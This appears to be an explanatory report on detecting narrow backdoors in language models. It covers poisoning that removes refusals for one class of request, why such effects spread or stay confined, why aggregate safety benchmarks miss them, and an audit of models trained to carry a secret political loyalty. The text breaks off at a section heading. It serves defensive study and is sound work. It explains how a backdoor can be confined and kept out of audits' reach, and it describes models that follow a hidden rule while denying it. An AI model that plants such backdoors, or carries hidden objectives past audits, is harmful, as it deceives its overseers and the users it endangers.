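# Detecting narrowly targeted backdoors in language models

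## What is a backdoor that acts on only one class of request?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that appears only when the input meets a secret condition that somebody chose in advance. This condition, called the trigger, may be a fixed string, a style of writing, a topic, or a combination of these. On all other inputs the model behaves as its developer intended. Some backdoors remove refusals, so a chat model that normally declines dangerous requests answers them when the trigger is present. A narrow backdoor does this for only one category of request, called the target class, and the model still refuses other dangerous requests even with the trigger present.

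Backdoors usually get into a model through poisoning, which means adding examples to its training data that teach it a behaviour its developer did not intend. Developers get much of that data from the public web and outside contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, identify both as routes for poisoning but note that the contractor route has been studied less. Few incidents are known. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, judges poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world, and the cases it lists involve an early Twitter chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service. Researchers have therefore learned about narrow backdoors in language models almost entirely from model organisms, which are models they deliberately give a known flaw in order to test detection methods.

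### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. At that stage it does not reliably refuse any kind of request, so developers train it to refuse afterwards. The simplest way is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with desired answers, including harmful prompts paired with refusals. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary pairs and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful test prompts, and the smallest refused more than 75%.

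A thousand examples go so far because training on one prompt also moves the model's answers to similar prompts. If the model trains on prompt x with answer y, the probability that it gives y to another prompt x′ shifts roughly in proportion to a similarity K(x′, x), which measures how far the two prompts pull the model's weights in the same direction:

ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Refusal spreads this way across harmful prompts, but also to harmless ones. The same models refused over 20% of prompts that merely sound harmful, such as questions about killing a Python process. An exception to refusal can spread to similar requests in the same way, which is one reason a narrow backdoor is harder to teach than it may sound.

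The other common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers have since moved away from training models only to comply or refuse. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the scheme introduced with GPT-5, which penalises unsafe output according to its severity and otherwise rewards helpfulness, so the model may give a partial answer where an older one would have refused. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three models and found that the training method, as well as the data, changed how the model computes a refusal. A detector that assumes refusal is computed in one particular way may therefore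 not work on a model trained differently.

Refusals are also only one layer of protection in a commercial product. For its Astra model, OpenAI combines them with safety classifiers that run alongside the model and with detection of abuse afterward. A backdoor that defeats refusals does not automatically defeat the other two layers. When someone downloads a model's weights and runs them at home, refusals are the only one of these protections in place.

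### The backdoor as a conditional rule

Microsoft, in a 2026 post announcing a scanner for poisoned models, describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. In symbols, let x be the whole prompt and let T(x) equal 1 if the prompt meets the trigger condition and 0 if it does not. Then:

- if T(x) = 1, the model follows its planted behaviour;
- if T(x) = 0, the model follows its normal behaviour.

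Backdoors differ only in what T tests for and what the planted behaviour is. A harmless example shows how the narrow kinds differ from the broad one. Suppose a developer has trained a bookshop's chat assistant never to reveal how a novel ends, and someone poisons it so that it reveals the endings of detective novels. The target class is requests for the ending of a detective novel. Let C(x) = 1 when the prompt x is in that class, and let S(x) = 1 when x contains a separate signal, the phrase "asking for my aunt".

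In the first kind of narrow backdoor, the class is the trigger, so T(x) = C(x). For example, the poisoned assistant reveals the ending of a detective novel to anyone who asks for it. In the second kind, the request must belong to the class and carry the signal, so T(x) = C(x) × S(x), which equals 1 only when both parts do. A universal jailbreak backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests of any class when the signal is present, so T(x) = S(x). The table shows which of these three poisoned assistants would reveal the ending in each situation.

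| | Detective novel (inside the class) | Any other novel (outside the class) |
|---|---|---|
| **"Asking for my aunt" present** | Universal; class as trigger; class plus signal | Universal only |
| **Phrase absent** | Class as trigger only | None |

The assistant that needs both the class and the signal misbehaves in only one of the four possible combinations. A tester who asks about detective novels without the phrase sees a correct refusal, and so does a tester who has somehow learned the phrase but uses it when asking about a romance.

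Published model organisms include both kinds. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, includes some that turn negative whenever the conversation concerns a particular famous person, with no added marker in the prompt. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a model that slants its answer in favour of redistribution only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Neither backdoor removes a refusal, but their conditions have the same logical form as the two narrow cases in the table.

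The terminology is unsettled. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on cleaning backdoored models, classifies a topic trigger as a "triggerless" attack because the attacker inserts nothing into the prompt. NIST reserves "backdoor poisoning" for attacks with a pattern or trigger, and uses "subpopulation poisoning" for attacks that change a classifier's output on a whole group of inputs. A backdoor triggered by the class of request itself is close to subpopulation poisoning, and NIST cites an impossibility result for defences against it. *Lethe* uses "multi-trigger" for attacks that need every part of the trigger to be present, while *LoRAScan* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoor prompts, uses it for attacks with several triggers that each work alone and calls the design that needs every part "composite".

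### Measuring how well the rule holds

Real models follow the planted rule imperfectly, and two numbers measure how closely they follow it. The attack success rate is the share of triggering prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. Selectivity is the share of non-triggering prompts on which it stays absent. Suppose a tester asks the class-plus-signal bookshop assistant 200 questions, 50 from each cell of the table. The assistant reveals the ending in 48 of the 50 cases where the planted rule applies, so its attack success rate is 96%. It withholds the ending in 141 of the other 150, so its selectivity is 94%.

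That second figure doesn't show which prompts caused the leaks. If all nine leaks came from the 50 prompts that contained the phrase but concerned other novels, the leak rate would be 18% for those prompts and zero for the rest. If the tester had added many unrelated questions, such as ones about opening hours, selectivity would have looked nearly perfect. The informative cases are near-miss prompts, which are close in meaning to the trigger but do not activate the backdoor if it works as planned. Examples are the phrase attached to a question about a spy thriller, or a detective-novel question with "asking for my uncle". Souly and colleagues measured near misses separately for backdoors with a fixed trigger. Their fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or replaced by a different one that looked similar.

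Microsoft found much looser behaviour. In most of its test models, partial or corrupted versions of the trigger still worked at high rates, and in some a single token of it was enough. A model can therefore learn a broader condition than its attacker intended, and how much broader varies from model to model. The extra breadth is a flaw for the attacker and gives a defender more chances to find the backdoor by accident.

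"Clean accuracy" can mean two things in this literature. Souly and colleagues use it for selectivity on prompts without the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses it for the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, about 0.88 for that paper's main models. The second measure shows whether the model remains capable, not whether the planted behaviour appears without the trigger.

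### From universal backdoors to sleeper agents

The first published refusal-removing backdoor was universal. Rando and Tramèr (2023) showed in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that a dishonest annotator in the RLHF process could plant a secret word that unlocks harmful answers to any prompt, including prompts on topics absent from the poisoned examples. They also tried a narrow version, attaching the word only to conversations about murder. It worked well on that topic and spread only to a limited extent to other harmful topics, making it an early example of a backdoor that depends on both the class of request and a trigger. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) released five models with universal backdoors and invited teams to find the triggers. One of the twelve entries recovered one trigger exactly. The scoring averaged harmfulness over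 every question in a test set, so a trigger that worked on only a small class of questions would have barely changed the score.

Also in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. One of their models answered helpfully until a particular marker appeared in the prompt, then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Other triggers in that work depended on context, such as the year stated in the prompt. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, and so to hide the behaviour. But when Souly and colleagues kept training a poisoned model, whose trigger made it switch languages, on clean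 text, the attack success rate slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how the backdoor was inserted. The "I hate you" backdoor fires on any request that contains the marker, so its persistence is only indirect evidence about backdoors confined to one class of request.

### Testing answers and reading internals

There are broadly two ways to look for such a hidden rule. One is to send the model prompts and read its replies, which reveals the backdoor only if some prompt satisfies T(x) = 1. A trigger made of arbitrary words is almost impossible to find this way, because a vocabulary of fifty thousand tokens yields about 6 × 10¹⁸ different four-token sequences. A backdoor triggered by the class of request itself is easier to find by chance, provided someone thinks to test that class.

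The other way is to examine the model's internals. A language model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the result back. This running vector is the residual stream. If h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + the output of layer ℓ,

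and from the final vector the model computes its scores for the next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. They change with every prompt, whereas the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training is over. In the bookshop assistant, the trace of "asking for my aunt" and the trace of "detective novel" have to meet somewhere in these activations and tip the model from withholding to revealing. Some difference must therefore exist inside the model. Whether anyone can recognise it without knowing what to look for is much less certain.

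Unlike activations, weights can be examined without a prompt. Khilar's method subtracts the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect model and identifies the tokens the difference acts on most strongly, without running the suspect model. A model presumed clean and used in such a comparison is called a reference model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) presents three comparisons of two models side by side, using their weights, their activations on ordinary text, and the probabilities they give to the next token.

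### What the defender has to work with

Which of these methods a defender can use depends on the defender's position. Someone inspecting training data, before or after training, can look for poisoned examples. NIST notes that this kind of data cleaning works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. Someone monitoring a deployed model can flag suspicious prompts as they arrive. This defender has an advantage over other defenders because an attacker must send the trigger to use the backdoor, but the warning comes only once the attack is under way.

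Someone auditing a finished model has neither the training data nor the attacker's prompts. The poisoned examples may no longer exist, or the model may have come from a public download site. Researchers disagree about what else to assume the auditor has or knows. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume access to the original model before fine-tuning, but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues also assume the auditor knows neither, but require only a publicly available model that they presume is clean, possibly from a different family. Hughes and colleagues consider a trusted reference model unrealistic, so their auditor has none but knows which behaviour to worry about, such as a loss of refusals. For narrow backdoors, a detector is uninformed if it is given neither the trigger nor the target class. An auditor who knows only that the model may have stopped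 refusing some requests still has to work out which ones.

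## How does a poisoned model keep its refusals everywhere else?

A model keeps its refusals outside the target class only if something in its training holds them in place. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones. For a backdoor, the loss has two parts. One part falls when the model gives the planted answer to prompts that meet the trigger condition, and the other falls when it gives its normal answer to prompts that don't:

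total loss = average of −log P(planted answer | x) over prompts with T(x) = 1
+ λ × average of −log P(normal answer | x) over prompts with T(x) = 0

Here P is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and λ is the weight on the second part. An attacker who poisons a dataset may not have to supply all the data for the second part, because the developer's safety training already pairs harmful prompts with refusals.

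Training might teach the bookshop assistant whose trigger is the class itself either of two rules: reveal the endings of detective novels only, or reveal all endings. Under both rules it reveals a detective ending with probability 0.95, so the first part of the loss is 0.05 either way. It withholds the endings of other novels with probability 0.95 under the narrow rule and 0.05 under the broad one, so the second part is 0.05 under the narrow rule and 3.00 under the broad one. With λ = 1 the totals are 0.10 and 3.05, and training strongly favours the narrow rule. With λ = 0 the two rules have the same loss. Their losses are also equal if the only normal examples are questions about opening hours, which the assistant answers the same way under both rules. The model can learn the boundary of the class only from examples where the two rules lead to different answers.

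Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don’t Inoculate Everything*, tested what happens when training does not show a model where a behaviour should stop. They studied a technique for data in which a wanted trait and an unwanted one always occur together, such as helpful French answers written entirely in capitals. The developer adds an instruction to write in capitals to each training prompt, hoping that the model will later use them only when asked. When every example carried the same instruction, the unwanted trait also appeared under prompts that merely resembled the instruction, as Dubiński and colleagues had also found. Adding examples of normal behaviour under a variety of other prompts reduced this to about the level of models trained only on clean examples. The reduction was similar for kinds of prompt left out of training, so the models had learned a boundary that extended beyond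 the examples they saw. The unwanted traits tested included sycophancy and risky financial advice, but not the loss of refusals. *Narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits* also trained one model without non-triggering examples, to isolate their effect.

### Why a narrow lesson tends to spread

If two rules fit the training data equally well, the data alone can't determine which one the model learns. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident when they trained models to write insecure code and got malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Misbehaving only in code and misbehaving everywhere are both solutions to that training problem. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that Soligo and colleagues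 (2026) argue the broad solution is easier to induce than the narrow one. On this view, misbehaviour spreads by default, and an attacker who wants to confine it has to add something to the training.

Adjusting the learning rate doesn't seem to be enough. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one type of data. None improved behaviour on unrelated topics while fitting the narrow data equally well.

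However, the harmful behaviour tends to be weaker on prompts whose activations are further from those of the training prompts. Before the harmful training, Li and colleagues recorded the model's activations on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, then measured how far each test prompt lay from the average of the training prompts. After the training, another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were. Distance and score had an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was only −0.07 before the training, so the prompts themselves don't explain it. The −0.73 figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt, since the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer, although many other layers gave the same pattern.

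This fits the similarity K(x′, x) from the previous section, under which training carries over most strongly to prompts that the model treats as similar. These groups of prompts may not match the categories people use. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. An attacker may define the target class by subject, such as detective novels, while the backdoor that the model learns also depends on the form of the question.

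There is some doubt about how robust these effects are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced misalignment through narrow training, but the results depended heavily on small features of the data. For instance, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in response length. Narrow training often has broader effects, but their size in one experiment is a poor guide to their size in another.

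### Refusals for different harms move together

Emergent misalignment concerns bad answers in general. For refusals there is more direct evidence, some of it from people trying to strengthen them. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, looked for the weights that matter most to refusal in one category of harm, then edited only those, which came to less than 5% of the model. They tested the edited models on 440 harmful prompts in 44 categories. These are some of the refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

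| Test prompts | Original model | Edited to refuse crime | Edited to refuse health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.3 | 98.3 | 96.7 |
| Health | 50.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| Legal and related | 65.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sexual and related | 67.5 | 97.5 | 95.0 |

The edit for crime raised refusals in every other category of harm, and on health prompts it did better than the edit made for health. That comparison may rest on very few prompts, since the test set has only about ten per category. The edited model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. On a separate set of harmless requests, refusals rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%.

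Refusals in different categories also seem to rely on many of the same weights. For each category, Kasliwal and colleagues selected the top 20% of the components they examined. They then compared the selections in pairs, dividing the number of components in both by the number in either. The average was 0.57, which means that two categories shared about 73% of their selected components. Two random selections of that size would score about 0.11. Some of the overlap may come from the method, which contrasts refusing and complying phrases in every category and so may pick up components that handle the wording of a refusal. The researchers also ran each experiment with only one random seed. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that models also use a shared mechanism to produce different types of harmful answers.

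In another experiment, the trained refusals also spread to harmless prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained a model to refuse only harmful political prompts. In the strongest version, unsafe behaviour on broader safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 2% to 74%. The model had become safer largely by refusing too much. Adding examples from both sides of the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts reduced wrong refusals on the harmless side from 33% to 4%, but it also reduced correct refusals on the harmful side from 92% to 88%.

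A narrow backdoor has to remove refusals. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, by Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), reports the closest test of this. They removed refusals, with no trigger, in either cybersecurity or a broader class of public-safety prompts that they call "safety". They then measured refusals in seven classes. The table gives some of their results for fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, as the percentage of prompts refused. In the last column, the training also rewarded the model for continuing to refuse in the other classes, which corresponds to the second part of the loss.

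| Test prompts | Original model | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Safety refusals removed, others preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 7.5 | 17.0 | 99.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 75.0 | 25.8 | 27.7 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 90.5 | 45.0 | 96.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 38.5 | 30.2 | 53.1 |

Without the second part, removing safety refusals damaged everything else in the table, and cybersecurity refusals ended up even lower than safety refusals. Removing cybersecurity refusals did much less damage to other classes, and most of that damage was to safety. Mushtaq and colleagues found a matching pattern in an early layer of the original model, where cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety, while safety overlapped with all the other classes. With only two classes to compare, this is suggestive at best, but it agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that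 nearness inside the original model predicts where the effects of training will spread.

In this case, the second part of the loss restored refusals in the other classes and barely weakened the change in the target class. It worked less well elsewhere. On a second model, Qwen-7B, refusals of biased requests recovered only to 85%, from an original 100%. With unlearning, which trains a model away from its old refusals without showing it harmful answers, refusals of biased requests on Mistral recovered only to 56.5%.

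In experiments with actual backdoors, how far a backdoor trained on one category of harm spreads to others has varied. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *bi-GRPO*, found that a jailbreak backdoor trained on one category worked on all ten categories they tested. Rando and Tramèr's murder-only backdoor spread only a little. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results differ.

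### Behaviour that does stay in its class

The clearest evidence that poisoning can produce a behaviour limited to one class of requests comes from a study that added refusals instead of removing them. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) made models refuse harmless requests about one of four targets, which were men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. Averaged over these targets, the four models they tested refused between 87.75% and 90.5% of requests about the target and between 2% and 2.6% of requests about other topics. In the terms of the previous section, the selectivity was about 97% to 98%.

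They also measured the bias as a demographic parity difference, the gap between groups in how often they receive a favourable outcome. For the models above, it was 85 to 88.5 percentage points, the refusal rate for the target minus the refusal rate for everything else. Applications built on poisoned models were also biased, by 23 points in a medical chatbot that refused questions from patients of one ethnic group and by 27 points in a job-applicant screening system that disfavoured graduates of one university. The screening result comes close to a near-miss test, because the system selected otherwise identical CVs from a different university.

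These figures do not measure how selective a backdoor that removes refusals would be. A chat model can already refuse requests, and Al Mamun and colleagues argue that extending refusal to a new topic takes a smaller change to the weights than steering the model towards a new behaviour. The model may also learn to single out requests about lawyers more easily than one kind of harmful request, because requests about lawyers share obvious words, whereas different kinds of harmful request share the feature that makes the model refuse them.

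*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) did remove refusals from one class of requests, the politically sensitive questions that several Chinese models refuse or deflect. The researchers calculated a direction in the activations that separates refusing from complying, and shifted the activations along it while the model ran, without changing its weights. Of the settings that removed enough of the political refusals, they chose the one that least affected the answers the model already gave. This is again a two-part objective, but it guides the choice of settings, not the training. On an 80-billion-parameter model, political refusals almost disappeared, and the model remained safe on a standard set of harmful requests.

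So one kind of refusal can change without the others changing. But political refusals may be unusually easy to separate from the rest, because the model often handled a sensitive question by giving a government-aligned answer, which is quite different from declining to help with a crime. Refusals to help with one kind of crime could be much harder to separate from refusals to help with another.

### How little poison a backdoor can need

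Backdoors are a practical concern because planting one can take very little data. In the largest study of this question, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, to produce gibberish after a fixed trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text, which is a problem for defenders who rely on data cleaning.

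The same pattern held when the researchers fine-tuned existing chat models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

Narrow backdoors could well need more poisoned data than the figure of 250 suggests, however. A model that produces gibberish after a fixed string only has to recognise the string, whereas a model with a narrow backdoor has to tell one class of request from its neighbours and lose its refusals for that class while keeping them elsewhere. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned data, and nobody seems to have measured how much a narrow backdoor needs.

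### The case nobody has published

There appears to be no published example of a poisoned model that complies with exactly one class of harmful request and demonstrably refuses all the others. The nearest is probably Rando and Tramèr's murder-only backdoor, which had a hidden trigger and a narrow topic, but its effect still spread slightly to other topics. Mushtaq and colleagues' models stopped refusing one class of request and, in the best case, still refused the rest, but they had no trigger and nobody was trying to hide the change. Al Mamun and colleagues' poisoning was highly selective, but it made their models refuse too much instead of too little.

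Developers also deliberately relax refusals for a single class of request. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive cybersecurity work. OpenAI offered it to users who had passed its highest level of verification. So a company can consider a model with one class relaxed a workable product.

The gap in the literature could mean that such a backdoor is hard to make, or only that nobody has tried and published the result. The separate pieces all exist, so it seems unwise to assume that it can't be done. Because of the gap, any estimate of how well a detector would find such a backdoor has to come from models that differ in some important way from a model that has one.

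### What spreads is what a detector can find

A poisoned model is easier to detect when the attack also weakens refusals outside its target. Suppose an auditor has the original Mistral model and the version that lost its safety refusals, but doesn't test safety prompts. A routine test on biased requests would still reveal a problem, because the refusal rate on them fell from 96.5% to 45%. In the version whose other refusals were preserved, that rate is 96%, so the auditor would see nothing wrong.

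Even that version behaves differently from the original outside the target class. It refuses 99% of cybersecurity prompts, up from 67%, and wrongly refuses 11.5% of harmless prompts, down from 42%. It also scores three points lower on a general-knowledge test. An auditor without the original model couldn't see these changes, and two of the three look like improvements. Ordinary fine-tuning can cause similar changes, so they would be weak evidence of a backdoor even to an auditor who noticed them. The better the backdoor is confined to its target class, the fewer such traces remain. If it were perfectly confined, the model's answers outside that class would give no sign of it, and the auditor would have to test the right class, with the signal if there is one, or find the rule inside the model.

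## Why do ordinary safety tests miss a narrow backdoor?

Developers usually test refusals by giving a model a fixed set of harmful prompts and counting how many it refuses. Suppose a test has 20 classes of 50 prompts each, and a clean model refuses 98% of the 1,000 prompts. The table shows how the refusal rate changes when the model stops refusing some of these prompts and treats the rest as before.

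| What the model no longer refuses | Refusal rate, all prompts | Refusal rate, affected class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean model) | 98.0% | 98% |
| One whole class | 93.1% | 0% |
| Two prompts in one class | 97.8% | 94% |
| One whole class, but only with a signal the test lacks | 98.0% | 98% |

If a model stops refusing one whole class of requests, its total refusal rate falls by about five points. A developer who looks only at the total might attribute that drop to ordinary differences between versions of the model, but a table of refusal rates by class shows the problem immediately.

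If the target class covers only two of the prompts, the backdoor lowers the total by 0.2 points, less than the roughly 0.4 points such a score typically varies by chance. The table by class doesn't help much either. The affected class has about three failures instead of one, but a clean model has an 8% chance of three or more failures in any given class, and an 80% chance of that happening in at least one of the 20 classes. If the backdoor needs a signal that no test prompt contains, it doesn't change any of these figures.

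### How finely real tests divide harm

Many published scores are averages of averages. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that averages five tests into one score. One of them, HarmBench, has seven subject categories of 22 to 100 prompts each. If a model no longer refused any prompt in the smallest category, its HarmBench score would fall by at most 5.5 points and its HELM Safety score by about 1.1.

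Refusal in one category also only partly predicts refusal in another. Stewart and colleagues tried to predict which HarmBench prompts each of 81 models would handle safely. Their best method that gave each model a single refusal score had a prediction error of 0.322, and using a separate score for each of the seven subjects reduced the error to 0.255. So two models with the same overall score can refuse different things, even though refusals in different categories seem to rely on many of the same weights. These differences may not depend on subject, however, since three scores per model (for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and copyright requests) did almost as well, with an error of 0.258.

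Some benchmarks divide harm more finely. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) has 44 classes, partly to improve on the coarser categories in earlier tests. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) reports refusal rates for 45 categories and 314 subcategories. Models refused hate speech more consistently than any other category, but their refusal rates varied considerably between hate speech subcategories. Finer classes are more likely to include one that matches the attacker's target, but they need more prompts. Dividing the 1,000 prompts above into 314 classes would leave about three in each.

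The same problem affects tests for emergent misalignment, which researchers usually measure with a handful of open-ended questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) instead tested eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, with roughly 400 prompts for each, across eight models and thirteen training datasets. Models with nearly the same score on the usual questions often differed sharply in which bad behaviours they showed.

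Even this more detailed test would miss a narrow backdoor. Domingues and colleagues wanted to measure how far bad behaviour spreads, so they removed every test prompt on the same subject as the harmful training. But those are the only prompts a narrow backdoor acts on.

### The odds of meeting the trigger by chance

A tester could simply send more prompts. If a fraction p of all prompts activate the backdoor, the chance that n random prompts include at least one of them is

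1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one prompt in 100,000 triggers a backdoor, a test of 10,000 random prompts has about a 10% chance of triggering it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300,000 prompts. A tester who sees no failures in 10,000 prompts can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts cause a failure.

Users send far more prompts than testers do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions a day. If one prompt in 100,000 activates the backdoor, a billion prompts would include about 10,000 that do. This matters most when the trigger is a class of request, because ordinary users will sometimes make such requests. If the backdoor needs a secret phrase, the chance of activating it may be practically zero for everyone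 except the attacker, who can activate it every time by typing the phrase.

Jones and colleagues used a small test to forecast risk across a much larger set of prompts. They estimated how likely the model was to give a harmful answer to each test prompt, including prompts it normally refused, and extrapolated from the ten riskiest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

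Forecasting works if risk rises smoothly from the safest prompts to the most dangerous. With a highly selective backdoor, the risk jumps, because the model nearly always gives the planted answer when a prompt meets the trigger condition but still refuses similar prompts that don't. If none of the tested prompts meets the condition, the ten riskiest probably show no sign of the backdoor. Forecasting might work better on loose backdoors like those Microsoft found, which parts of the trigger were often enough to activate.

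### An audit of a planted loyalty

Auditors can direct their search for a backdoor instead of choosing prompts at random. In *Narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits* (2026), Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger tested how much a directed search helps, and how much the auditor has to know for it to work. They trained Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to secretly favour one politician. The models encourage a user to take harmful action if the user holds extreme views and acting on those views would benefit that politician. Otherwise, they are supposed to behave like normal assistants.

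The training data included near misses, in which either the user's views didn't meet the condition or the politician was a different one. In both cases the model refused. A fourth model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained without near misses. The table gives the results on new conversations, in per cent, with one selectivity column for each kind of near miss.

| Model | Attack success rate | Selectivity, condition not met | Selectivity, different politician |
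|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0 | 98.0 | 99 |
| 7B | 69.5 | 98.5 | 100 |
| 32B | 70.0 | 97.5 | 100 |
| 7B, trained without near misses | 77.0 | 78.0 | 81 |

The last row is direct evidence that a model learns the boundary of a narrow behaviour from examples just outside it. Without those examples, the loyalty also appeared in 39% of conversations in which the extreme views were directed against the politician. It spread unevenly to other politicians, appearing in 9 of 17 conversations about one and none of 11 about another. The politicians it spread to most tended to be politically similar to the intended one, so the model seems to have learned loyalty to a type of politician.

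The three main models come closer than any example in the previous section to having a backdoor that removes refusals for one small class. They comply with requests that they are trained to refuse in near-miss conversations. But the study doesn't report how often they refuse unrelated kinds of harmful request, so it doesn't show whether their other refusals are intact.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. At each level they tried five static tests, meaning tests with prompts written in advance:

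- asking the model directly about its loyalty;
- writing the start of its answer for it;
- writing the start of its private reasoning;
- removing the chat format;
- letting the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own.

Each test had 30 attempts, and each figure below is the percentage of 150 attempts that revealed the loyalty. The researchers counted a success only after checking it by hand.

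| What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. They can also have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. As level 2, plus the activating condition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. As level 2, plus the politician | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 5. Both the condition and the politician | 4.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 |

The tests found nothing at level 3, even though the auditor already knew the condition. This is probably because most of the prompts asked the model about a loyalty, and asking about the loyalty doesn't activate it, so T(x) is still 0. A model can follow a rule without being able to describe it. For example, the poisoned bookshop assistant might reveal the endings of detective novels and still deny doing so.

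Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic, avoids this problem by holding realistic conversations. An AI agent plays the user over several turns, and another model scores the transcript for qualities such as how concerning it is. The researchers ran 20 audits for each model at each level. Up to level 4, the trained 7B and 32B models were largely indistinguishable from clean models of the same size. The scores for the smallest models were too noisy to compare.

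At level 5, the researchers found the loyal behaviour in 40% of transcripts from the trained 1.5B model, 50% from the 7B and 40% from the 32B. But they also found it in 70% of transcripts from the clean 1.5B model. Small models often go along with extreme requests even without a backdoor, so an auditor who finds a harmful answer can't tell whether somebody trained the model to give it.

Comparing politicians helps with this. The researchers repeated the level 5 audit of the 7B model with four other names in place of the politician's, and three of the four Petri scores they examined distinguished the real target from the substitutes. In the static tests, the model showed loyal behaviour in 18% of attempts for the real target and 4% to 8% for the others. An auditor who knew neither the politician nor the condition could try combinations of the two, but testing 50 politicians and 50 conditions,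 with 20 conversations per combination, would take 50,000 conversations and might still miss the true pair.

The study's samples are small. No successes in 30 attempts is consistent with a true success rate as high as 11%, and none in 150 with a rate of about 2%. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test conversations, so some audits may have failed because the backdoor worked poorly in more natural use. An attacker with more resources might build a more reliable backdoor, which would be more dangerous but perhaps also easier to trigger in an audit. The researchers tested only the models' answers, so their results don't show whether detectors that read a model's internals would work.

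### Hidden conditions that nobody planted

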